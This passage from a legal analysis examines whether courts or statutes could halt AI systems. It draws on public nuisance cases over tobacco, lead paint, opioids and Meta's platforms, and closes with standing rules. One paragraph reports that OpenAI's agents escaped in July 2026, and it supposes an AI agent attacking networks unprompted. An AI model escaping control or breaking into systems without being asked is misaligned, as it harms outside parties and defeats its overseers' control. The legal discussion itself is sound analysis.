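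#### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The plan would let the government block risky training, whereas the October draft dealt with release and use. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

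A compulsory wait avoids the hardest part of using an emergency power, which is proving that a particular model is dangerous, but it also delays safe models. The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), which may change the proposals' prospects.

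### Abuse and disuse

People who oppose any halt power worry most about who will hold it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It would prefer that developers voluntarily share new models with government testers a few weeks before release. The June withdrawal makes the fear of abuse reasonable. But officials achieved that withdrawal under laws meant for something else, so not passing an AI statute does not prevent them from using such power.

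A statute can make abuse harder by limiting how long officials may act alone. The Supreme Court required such limits for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor could hold up a film only briefly before going to court, the censor had the burden of proof, and the court had to decide promptly. Whether the output of AI models is protected speech is unsettled, but if judges decide it is, the Constitution may require similar safeguards for a power to block it. The Clean Air Act's 60-day limit on emergency orders serves much the same purpose. For AI, a shorter limit would probably give officials enough time to stop an immediate danger without letting them restrict a company for months on their own authority.

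Disuse is harder to prevent, because a deadline has no effect if officials never use the power. They can also start a case and then drop it. In February 2023, EPA used section 303 against a neoprene plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, over emissions of chloroprene, which it considers a likely human carcinogen. It asked for a preliminary injunction the next month. The judge had not ruled when a new administration dropped the case in March 2025.

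Congress gave citizens their own right to sue under RCRA in 1984 because it concluded that EPA had not been diligent. EPA can block such a suit only by taking its own diligent steps against the danger. Citizens must usually give 90 days' notice before suing, which would be far too long in an AI emergency. Workplace safety law has a quicker remedy. If the labour secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker in danger can ask a judge to compel the secretary to do so. An AI statute could give the same right to a developer's engineers and embedded evaluators, who would often see the danger first.

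## Whether selling a product can be a public nuisance

Until legislators pass such a statute, most plaintiffs who want a court to halt an AI system will have to rely on public nuisance. The obvious defence for AI companies is that they offer a lawful product to people who want it. The Missouri court closed the Excelsior powder works because of where it stood, and did not consider whether selling gunpowder to a distant quarry could also be a nuisance. Since the 1990s, American governments have tried to extend the doctrine from dangerous places to dangerous products. They have collected a great deal of money, mostly through settlements, but lost most of the important rulings.

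### Tobacco, lead paint and opioids

Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994, and other states followed. They argued, among other things, that the companies had created a public nuisance by making so many people ill at the states' expense. Kendrick calls public nuisance a major force behind the 1998 settlements. In the largest, the manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up some kinds of marketing, such as cartoon characters. The settlement is a weak legal precedent because the companies settled before any appeal court had decided whether selling cigarettes was a nuisance, and a federal judge in Texas had thrown out that state's nuisance claim in 1997.

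Lead paint lawsuits did produce appeal rulings. Small children swallow flakes and dust from old paint, and the lead permanently damages their brains. Towns and counties in New Jersey sued the manufacturers for the cost of removing the paint and treating the children. The state's supreme court dismissed their claims in 2007, before any trial, because it thought allowing them would create "a new and entirely unbounded tort". In Rhode Island, a jury found three companies liable, and the state proposed a clean-up costing about $2.4 billion. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2008.

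California's courts reached the opposite result. Ten cities and counties argued that Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was poisonous. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. According to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), the appeal court agreed that the paint was a nuisance even though no statute or regulation had declared it unlawful, but found too little evidence that the companies had caused the danger in homes built after 1950. The County of Santa Clara, one of the plaintiffs, reports that a judge then cut the fund to $409 million. In 2019, after 19 years of litigation, the companies settled for $305 million. *California settles decades-long lawsuit over lead paint, but outcome is bittersweet* (Schneyer, 2019) describes the settlement as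 a rare success for a public nuisance claim.

In the opioid cases, governments argue that companies supplied far more painkillers than patients could legitimately need, and left the public to deal with addiction, crime and overdose deaths. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021. Two Ohio counties won $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The Ohio Supreme Court put that judgment in doubt in December 2024 when it decided that a state statute barred the claim, as Smyth (2024) reported in *Ohio Supreme Court says counties can’t sue pharmacy chains*.

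Plaintiffs did better in West Virginia. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, Keenan (2025) wrote for three federal appeal judges who agreed that oversupplying opioids can be a public nuisance under state law. A city and a county want three distributors to fund a 15-year, $2.5 billion plan for prevention and treatment. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider, so the plaintiffs have not yet won that money. West Virginia's supreme court had declined to settle the question of state law, so the ruling is a prediction that state judges are free to reject. According to Carrier Management (2025), the distributors had earlier agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of similar suits nationwide, but West Virginia communities stayed out in the hope of getting more.

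The most important ruling of 2026 came in March, when Maryland's supreme court held that dispensing opioids under licence, or managing the insurance benefits that pay for them, cannot be a public nuisance. Booth wrote the majority opinion in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* (2026). (The Fourth Circuit's *In re Express Scripts* is a separate case.) A month later the court threw out a $152 million verdict that Baltimore had won against two distributors, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026). According to the law firm Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026), the court also rejected nuisance claims against energy companies over climate change, although courts in Hawaii and Colorado had let similar suits go ahead.

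Courts mostly decided these cases on four questions: whether the harm affected a public right, whether the defendant controlled the product when it did harm, how directly the defendant caused the harm, and whether product liability law already covered the dispute.

### A public right or many private injuries

The comments to section 821B of the Restatement explain that a public right is collective, unlike each person's right not to be assaulted, defrauded or negligently injured. Even a thousand assaults therefore violate only private rights. Clean air, clean water and open roads are the standard examples of public rights, because nobody can divide them into individual shares.

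In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court used this distinction against Chicago, which had sued gun makers. The judges suspected that the city was really asserting each resident's right not to be assaulted. They reasoned that if the public had a right to be free from the threat that people will misuse lawful products, cities could sue brewers over drunk drivers and phone makers over distracted ones. Maryland's judges found this persuasive and added fast food restaurants to the list of possible defendants.

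Courts that ruled for the plaintiffs focused more on the community than on the buyer. The California appeal court treated housing as a shared community resource, like the water supply, so poisoning it on a large scale harmed the public. Keenan described how crime rose in and around Huntington, property values fell and the number of children in foster care doubled, affecting many people who had never taken an opioid.

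Justice Killough agreed with the outcome in Maryland but thought the majority had gone too far, and suggested a more useful test. Under it, a judge asks whether the right is to a public good, such as health or water, and then whether the harm reaches the public at large or everyone who comes into contact with the nuisance. Contaminated drinking water meets both conditions. Opioids fail the second because many patients take them safely. A lawful product could still meet both, and Killough gave the example of a food company that supplies school lunches containing an approved ingredient it knows or should know is toxic. Every child who eats the lunch is exposed, and the regulator never had the information it needed to stop it.

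### Control of the product

The Rhode Island court held that the manufacturers were not liable because they no longer controlled the lead pigment when it harmed children. By then, the paint had usually belonged to someone else for decades. Oklahoma's court reasoned similarly about Johnson & Johnson, whose drugs passed through several levels of distribution, and added that the company could not end the alleged nuisance. California doesn't require control at the time of the harm, so a company can be liable there if it knowingly created or helped create the danger.

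Unlike a paint maker, a company that hosts an AI model runs its product on computers that it owns or rents. It is more like the owner of a gunpowder mill than a shop that sells gunpowder, because it can filter requests, close an account or switch the model off while the harm is still going on.

A developer that has published a model's weights is much more like the paint maker, because it cannot recall the copies. Meta, one of the five defendants in San Francisco, has published the weights of many models. A nuisance suit over a model already released this way would probably fail under the Rhode Island or Oklahoma approach. The developer does control the decision to publish, so a plaintiff would have a better chance by suing before release, but would then have to prove an anticipatory nuisance.

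AI companies can have the control that nuisance law requires even if, as the San Francisco nonprofits allege, they cannot reliably control their systems. A defence lawyer might argue otherwise, but that would confuse control over how a system behaves with the ability to stop running it. Excelsior could not guarantee that its gunpowder would never explode, but it could stop running the mill, so a court could order it to stop.

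The nonprofits also have better precedents than Florida. They can cite the California lead paint decision, although trial judges in that state have disagreed about opioids. One ruled against Los Angeles County and other governments in 2021, as Legal Newsline's *Oklahoma Supreme Court throws out $465M verdict* mentions, while a federal judge in San Francisco found Walgreens liable the next year. In Florida, an appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers in 2001 and described the county's request for safer designs as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. Florida's attorney general can answer that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, keeps control of its product after the sale, but this does not address the objection to regulating through the courts.

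### How direct the cause must be

In 2007 Missouri's supreme court, which had also closed the Excelsior works, rejected a lead paint claim by St. Louis because the city could not show whose paint was in which building. A plaintiff suing over a hosted AI model may have better evidence, since they can use the company's logs to trace which model answered which user. If an attacker ran a copy of a published model at home, there may be no logs.

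A harder problem is that other people's decisions often come between the product and the harm. The trial judge in the Huntington case thought that doctors who overprescribed, pharmacists who filled their prescriptions and people who diverted the drugs had broken the chain of causation. Keenan answered that, under West Virginia law, someone else's act does not break the chain if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. There was evidence that the distributors could have foreseen these acts. AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders from one local pharmacy that exceeded the company's own limits, but reported only 16 of them to the authorities as suspicious. In a given year, the top 1 percent of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40 percent of the doses, and the distributors had access to data that would have identified those prescribers.

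An AI company's abuse reports could be equally damaging. If its staff had flagged hundreds of users for trying to break into networks but closed only a few of their accounts, the company would struggle to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable. It would have a much better defence if it had closed those accounts promptly.

Under West Virginia law, the plaintiff would also have to show that the injury would not have happened without the company's conduct. The company could argue that a hacker whom its model refused might have gotten the same help from another. The distributors could not easily argue that other suppliers would have caused the same injury, because the three of them together held about 90 percent of the national market.

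### Whether product liability law already covers it

Product liability law lets a person sue a manufacturer over an injury caused by a defective product or an inadequate warning. The American Law Institute now thinks such suits are the better way to deal with dangerous products. A comment to section 8 of its 2020 volume on liability for economic harm, part of the third Restatement, calls public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for suits over products such as tobacco, guns and lead paint, and recommends legislation if other law leaves a gap. Oklahoma's judges took a similar view of the state's complaint that Johnson & Johnson failed to warn doctors about opioids. They regarded it as a product liability claim under another name.

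Keenan replied that product liability compensates individuals for their injuries, while public nuisance lets a government end a harm to the community, including harm to people who never used the product.

Section 8 is also less of an obstacle to a halt order than to a damages claim, because it deals with compensation for economic loss. Another comment to the same section says that public officials can commonly get an injunction against a nuisance even if they cannot recover money. Killough criticised the Maryland majority for treating the "inapt vehicle" remark as a judgment on public nuisance in general. These points help plaintiffs who want an order instead of damages, but they still have to prove interference with a public right.

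Ohio is stricter because its product liability statute expressly covers public nuisance claims. The law firm Dechert (2024) quotes the court's conclusion that this includes claims "seeking equitable relief", meaning court orders such as injunctions. A plaintiff who wanted to halt an AI product in Ohio would probably need a claim other than public nuisance.

AI companies may have to choose between two defences. Software companies often argue that they provide a service rather than a product, which would keep them outside product liability law. A company that wins that argument can hardly also argue that product liability law displaces the nuisance claim.

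Maryland's court had another reason for not treating opioid sales as a public nuisance. Federal and state agencies regulate every stage of those sales, from national production quotas to the pharmacist's decision to fill a prescription, and the judges did not want to second-guess that system. That reason does not apply to AI, which has no comparable system of regulation.

### The dispute over the new public nuisance

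Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia University, is the leading academic critic of these suits. In *The New Public Nuisance* (2023), a reply to Kendrick, he argues that the suits conflict with the rule of law and with democratic accountability. In his view, the 1979 Restatement let judges decide what the public needs without tying them to precedent or to anything a legislature had forbidden. He also objects that partnerships between public prosecutors and personal-injury lawyers are likely to deter some conduct too much and other conduct too little.

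The American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits, makes a cruder version of this argument. It calls the modern claim a "Super Tort" that lets lawyers sue whole industries for a share of the proceeds without proving fault or causation. The association, which has an interest in the outcome, filed a brief in the Maryland case urging the court to leave product risks to regulators and product liability law.

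Kendrick answers that public nuisance has long dealt with harmful products. The Maryland decision itself lends this some support, since it quotes a seventeenth-century list of nuisances that includes butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit to consume. Kendrick also thinks the doctrine is most useful when regulators perform badly, and bases it on the ordinary principle that anyone who creates a risk owes a duty to the people it endangers. David Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University, likewise defends these suits as a response to political failure. Kendrick also took part in the litigation, as one of the lawyers for a group of legal scholars who filed a brief in the Huntington case.

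The objection about lawyers' fees is weaker against a suit for a halt order, which creates no large fund to share, but the objection about accountability is stronger, since a halt could decide national policy on a technology. Kendrick's argument seems strongest where a danger is already hurting the public and no regulator has the power to deal with it. It is harder to apply to a danger that is only forecast, because regulators who have not acted may disagree with the forecast.

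A legislature can also remove much of the uncertainty by defining the nuisance in a statute. Maryland did this in 2024 for certain conduct by the gun industry and in 2025, after the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, for transport companies that damage public infrastructure badly enough to close it. A similar law could cover AI agents that disable public computer systems, and developers would know the rule before they released anything.

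### A hacking model and a harmful chatbot

Suppose criminals use a company's hosted AI model to attack computer networks in one state. Over six months they disrupt a water utility, disable a county's emergency phone line and steal files from forty businesses. The company's staff notice the pattern and do very little.

The stolen files look like forty private injuries, but the water supply and the phone line serve everyone in the area, including people who have never used AI. Access to them is close to the classic idea of a public right. Unlike the gun makers in Chicago, the company can cut off the attackers, and judging by its own records, it seems to have foreseen the attacks. Product liability law would not help much, because a town that has lost its phone line for a week may have no physical injury to sue over. The nuisance claim is weakest on causation, since the attackers might have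 succeeded with another company's model.

The plaintiffs have an even stronger case if an AI agent attacks a network without any user asking it to. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the company was carrying on a dangerous activity that affected outsiders, as Excelsior had done. Most of the arguments about products would not apply, because OpenAI was not selling anything to a willing customer. One such escape may not be enough, though. Maryland's highest court held in 1943 that a single gambling conviction did not turn a billiard hall into a nuisance, because a nuisance "necessarily involves the idea of continuance". The plaintiffs would need a pattern of escapes, and evidence that the escapes threatened more than one company's property.

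Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions or self-harm in 300 of its two million users in a state. The company has as much control as in the hacking example, and could change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. But each of the 300 has suffered a personal injury in a private conversation, and most other users have not been harmed. Under Killough's test, this looks more like opioids than contaminated water. Product liability law was designed for such injuries, and the families can sue under it.

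A state could argue that the injuries add up to a public health problem that burdens its schools and hospitals. That argument has a reasonable chance under the West Virginia ruling but a poor one in Maryland. Killough considered a similar case, in which a social media company deliberately promotes content that its own research shows harms teenagers, and could not say whether this would be a public nuisance. New Mexico's case against Meta tests the same idea.

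The hacking model therefore fits a public right much better. This is awkward for Florida, whose June complaint is mainly about injured users, but more encouraging for the nonprofits in San Francisco, who rely heavily on break-ins. Even so, proving a nuisance would not entitle them to a halt order. Maryland's courts say an injunction against a nuisance should go no further than is absolutely necessary to protect the plaintiff's rights. Under that rule, a judge who could stop the break-ins with a narrower order would have to refuse to order a halt.

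## The New Mexico order against Meta and other social media cases

On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge issued a narrower order of this kind against Meta. Bryan Biedscheid, chief judge of a state court in Santa Fe, ruled that Meta was causing a public nuisance through the way it ran Facebook and Instagram. He ordered Meta to change both services for teenagers and pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, but let both stay open.

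Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, filed the complaint on December 5, 2023. Meta moved the case to federal court two weeks later, but it was back in Santa Fe by June 2024, when Judge Biedscheid refused to dismiss it. He split the trial in two, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026). From February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury heard claims that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' risks, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms without proper information about those risks. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury from May 4 to May 22.

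### Private use and public harm

Meta argued that its services are private and that the state was really describing many individual injuries. Its lawyers also compared the case to one against a factory that pollutes a town. They said a court should make the owner stop the emissions and repair the damage, but should not close the factory, interfere with what it makes, or charge the owner for illnesses the smoke did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the analogy and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

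He found that that pollution had spread to institutions everyone relies on. School staff said they constantly battled Instagram for pupils' attention. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, described children sleeping in emergency-room hallways until a psychiatric bed came free. A police commander testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first, and that most of the reports were junk.

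An example in the Restatement helped the state. Pollution that deprives a hundred landowners of water from a stream is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it becomes one if it kills the fish that everyone has a right to catch. Biedscheid thought Meta's conduct was like the pollution that kills the fish, because it burdened schools, hospitals and police.

This test is easy to meet, because almost any common type of injury, including those from car crashes, eventually costs hospitals and police money. Biedscheid did not explain what would limit the doctrine. The Illinois and Maryland judges who rejected claims over guns and opioids were worried about this lack of a limit.

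Biedscheid also reached the same result through a 1940 New Mexico Supreme Court decision, *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere*, which concerned an untrained man who practised medicine. Each patient saw him privately, but the court reasoned that someone who treats the public at large without knowing how endangers the whole community. Biedscheid concluded from the case that a public nuisance in New Mexico need not involve land, and that it need not block access to a shared resource if it threatens the community's health.

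To decide whether the interference was unreasonable, the judge began with the jury's verdict, because the Restatement lets a court consider whether the conduct broke a statute. This step is a little loose, since the violations the jury found concerned what Meta told users, while much of the nuisance lay in how the products worked. But he also found that the state had met the Restatement's other tests, and that each was enough by itself.

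### The evidence on causation

The state had to connect Meta to a decline in teenagers' mental health that has many possible causes. It began with official surveys, which showed that major depressive episodes among young people in New Mexico more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. The adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013.

Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, then used a 2023 state survey to estimate how much of the problem came from social media, adjusting for the other influences the survey had recorded. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Such a survey cannot easily rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online. The psychologist Jean Twenge partly addressed this limitation by describing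 studies that followed teenagers over time, and experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed.

Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes these harms. Biedscheid thought they had looked at too little of the evidence. He also pointed out that none of them regularly treated patients, which is a weak reason to discount their reading of statistical studies.

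Meta's own documents were harder to explain away:

- A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications as "addictive-like".
- A June 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children found that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.
- In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.
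- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

These documents are stronger evidence that Meta knew of the danger than the survey estimates are, and they concern its own products. Ward's figures covered social media in general, and more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. The state's own witness conceded that criminals mostly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. Biedscheid relied on school officials who said Instagram caused them the most trouble. He also followed the California lead paint decision, which requires a company that is a substantial factor in a nuisance to help abate it even if others contributed.

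### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Meta argued that this barred the whole claim. Biedscheid found no binding authority on the point and followed courts elsewhere that distinguish a platform's design from the material on it. In one of those cases, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, because the alleged danger came from the filter and the app's system of rewards. Another, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

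The reasoning in *Anderson* can also hurt plaintiffs. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, the First Amendment's protection of speech may limit what a court can do about it. Biedscheid faced this problem when deciding on a remedy. He had found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make the platforms compulsive for teenagers, but he left all three in place because they determine how users see other people's posts. He was willing to restrict notifications and "like" counts, which Meta could change without affecting the posts.

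So a design-based claim can overcome a Section 230 defense without changing the design. Biedscheid ordered warnings and education for the features he left alone. This seems a weak remedy for a product he had called "irresistibly compelling" for many users.

The New Mexico Department of Justice describes the ruling as the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence. Four days later, the California Attorney General (2026) announced that the federal appeals court in San Francisco had dismissed Meta's appeal, which was based on Section 230, and had refused to stop the trial in a separate case brought by other states.

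### What the judge ordered and refused

The decree covers users in New Mexico and lasts five years. Meta must report on its progress every six months. Among other things, the company must:

- limit each user under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, about three hours a day
- stop most notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and during school hours
- hide "like" counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them
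- stop recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to, and stop those adults from messaging them
- disable all the accounts of any adult it finds exploiting children sexually
- have a person review every report of new child abuse images before sending it on
- prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots, and prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor
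- show minors a safety banner at least once a week, and adults at least once a month.

On the first day of the May trial, Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* that the state was asking for $3.7 billion. The judge cut that sum by about 85 percent and refused several of the state's main requests.

| Request | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion, for a 15-year plan | $567 million, to spend within five years | A longer plan would treat future harms, other platforms share the blame, and Meta should not have to build clinics |
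| Strict proof of age, such as identity documents or a judge's ruling | Meta's own plan, including deletion of accounts whose owners appear to be under 13 and do not prove otherwise within 30 days | Children's privacy law limits data collection, and users would move to other platforms |
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | Refused | Vague, disruptive to the business and probably unconstitutional |
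| An end to fully encrypted messages | Instagram must not bring them back; Facebook and WhatsApp may keep them | Few local teenagers use Facebook, and encryption protects privacy |
| A child safety monitor | Refused, though the judge may appoint one later | The monitor would have chosen its own standards |

The judge did not accept the existence of Meta's competitors as a defence to liability, but he considered it a good reason to limit the remedy. He wrote that major restrictions on Meta alone could damage the company unreasonably while teenagers moved to other platforms, and that rules on infinite scroll should come from legislators or regulators. OpenAI makes the same point when it asks for industry-wide policies.

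The abatement fund may be vulnerable on appeal. Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case that created one, and $420 million of the $567 million is for treatment. He relied partly on the Fourth Circuit's 2025 ruling in the Huntington opioid case, which held that abatement under West Virginia law can include making a defendant pay for efforts to eliminate the harm. That ruling supports the state, but a year later, in the Express Scripts case, the same court classed money for addiction treatment as damages. If New Mexico's appeals courts took that narrower view, the state would have trouble defending the treatment money under its nuisance statute, which provides only for abatement. It might still defend the award under judge-made nuisance law, which allows some damages.

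### The appeal and the threat to leave

Meta said it would appeal, according to KANW (2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask Biedscheid to make the company pay in the meantime. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running during an appeal, so the company cannot wait for the order to expire. But Meta has no deadline for introducing the new safety measures, as Education Week (2026) points out.

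Before the May trial, Meta told Fortune (2026) that no company could meet New Mexico's demands and that it "may have no choice" but to cut off users in the state. Its lawyers argued in a court filing that separate apps for one state made no economic or engineering sense, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. Torrez called the threat proof of how little Meta cared about children's safety.

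Meta made that threat in response to the state's full list, and the judge later refused many of the items. He adopted Meta's own proposals for much of the rest, which makes it harder for the company to call compliance impossible. Meta also may not need separate apps. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* describes a simple way to identify the users the order covers by checking whether their internet address is in New Mexico. That would miss some people, but probably not enough to make the order ineffective.

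### The school districts and the other states

School districts, including Los Angeles Unified, are suing companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok over the same products (Sanganeria, 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*). Many of the districts' cases are part of a multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles similar suits from around the country before trial. Since 2022, this litigation has gathered thousands of cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

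In autumn 2024 Gonzalez Rogers let most of the school districts' negligence and public nuisance claims proceed, although she held that Section 230 protected some of the features they challenged. Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, had ruled against school districts with similar claims that June. Both judges were deciding whether the claims could go forward, so neither had to decide whether the platforms had harmed a school.

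In June 2026, a jury was due to consider the nuisance claim of Breathitt County, a small rural school district in Kentucky. The court and the parties had chosen its case as a test for about 1,200 others. The district wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the effects of social media on its pupils. TikTok, Snap, YouTube and finally Meta settled in May without disclosing the terms, according to Fortune (2026). The settlements covered only Breathitt County and left its nuisance theory untested.

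Juries have also been hearing personal injury claims. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million after finding Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That verdict compensates one person, whereas the districts and states also want to change the products.

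In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states in a joint lawsuit to take Meta to trial, before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. They relied on consumer-protection and children's privacy laws, not public nuisance. In June she had refused to rule for Meta without a trial because the two sides disagreed about facts such as whether its design was harmful, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

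The trial opened on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that it resolved claims by 47 states. New Mexico is not among the states listed in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta agreed to:

- a limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which a parent can lift
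- a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which a parent can also lift
- an option for teenagers to see a feed without personalised recommendations
- a ban on "like" counts and cosmetic-surgery filters for minors
- an independent auditor with wide access to information.

The auditor and the unpersonalised feed resemble measures that Biedscheid had refused to impose three weeks earlier. A company can agree to changes that a judge would hesitate to order, and its consent removes most of the constitutional difficulty. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day she received it. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that her approval started a six-month deadline for the product changes.

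The settlement also partly addresses the problem of competitors. Meta owes the states $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to about $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). If they do, the daily limit would also drop to one hour. Gonzalez Rogers doubted they would, the Daily Journal reports, because the other companies were not parties to the case. An AI developer could accept a similar clause, with stricter limits on its models once its rivals agreed to the same ones.

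Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. As JURIST notes, the settlement does not release the school districts' claims or set a legal standard for anyone else, so it is mostly useful to plaintiffs suing AI companies as a model for negotiation.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Florida and the eight states suing OpenAI could borrow Biedscheid's reasoning about public rights almost unchanged, because they also allege private injuries that add up to a public health problem. The untrained practitioner of 1940 may be their best analogy, since the eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice to people who consult it alone. But Biedscheid is a trial judge, and his ruling does not bind courts in other states. The Maryland supreme court's contrary view of opioid sales will probably carry more weight.

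Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safeguards, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were misusing its chatbots. He held that a company should expect such misuse. This holding would also help a plaintiff whose computers were attacked by a criminal using a chatbot.

The evidence behind the chatbot order was thin. The judge's findings of fact cover the subject in one short paragraph, based on one expert's testimony. That was probably enough for a ban on sexualised conversations with children, which few people would defend, but it would not support an order to withdraw a chatbot. Even this narrow ban may be hard to obey fully, because Meta must "prevent" the conversations and no developer can guarantee what a chatbot will say.

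Section 230 should be a weaker defence for a chatbot than for Instagram. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its company would struggle to argue that somebody else provided them. The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle. Biedscheid could restrict notifications without affecting what anyone posted, but a chatbot's answers are nearly the whole product. Florida wants ChatGPT to stop talking like a person, and OpenAI could argue that this regulates speech much more directly than limiting notifications. OpenAI would find that argument much harder to make against a time limit for minors or an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

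The causation findings would be the hardest to reproduce in a chatbot case. New Mexico had a decade of state surveys, two warnings from the U.S. Surgeon General, a large body of outside research and Meta's own studies going back to 2018. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022. A state that wanted similar proof about chatbots would need several years of surveys asking teenagers about them. OpenAI's internal research might shorten the wait if plaintiffs can get it.

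A plaintiff needs much less of this research to prove hacking by an AI agent, because server logs can show which agent broke in. But to stop the next model, the plaintiff must also show what it is likely to do. New Mexico courts will forbid a future nuisance only if it is "highly probable". If the danger is "uncertain or contingent", they may leave the plaintiff to seek damages after the harm occurs. Biedscheid applied that rule to harm that was already happening on a large scale.

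Even on that record, the judge ordered Meta to redesign only parts of the service, 32 months after the complaint, and treated closing it as excessive. The Missouri court, by contrast, closed the Excelsior powder works because nobody knew how to run it safely. Plaintiffs seeking an order to halt an AI developer would need similar evidence that no smaller change would work.

The lawsuit affected Meta before the judge ruled. Biedscheid found that the company had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case, and he barred it for five years from weakening the decree's minimum protections without the state's agreement or his permission. A Florida judge could similarly order OpenAI not to end its pause in training until it had shown the court the safeguards it promised.

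## Who has standing to ask a court to stop an AI system

Raúl Torrez could sue Meta over a wrong to the public because he was New Mexico's attorney general. Most people who want to stop an AI system hold no public office, so a judge may dismiss their case without considering whether the system is dangerous. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue before an AI disaster happened.

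Two rules can keep a plaintiff out of court. One is constitutional standing, which applies in federal court because Article III of the U.S. Constitution limits federal judges to real "cases" and "controversies". The plaintiff must show that an injury is actual or imminent, that it is linked to the defendant's conduct (causation), and that a court order would probably help (redressability). The judge in *Hunt* applied these three requirements.

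The other is the special-injury rule, which comes from nuisance law and applies to private plaintiffs. California's version, section 3493 of the Civil Code, lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person.

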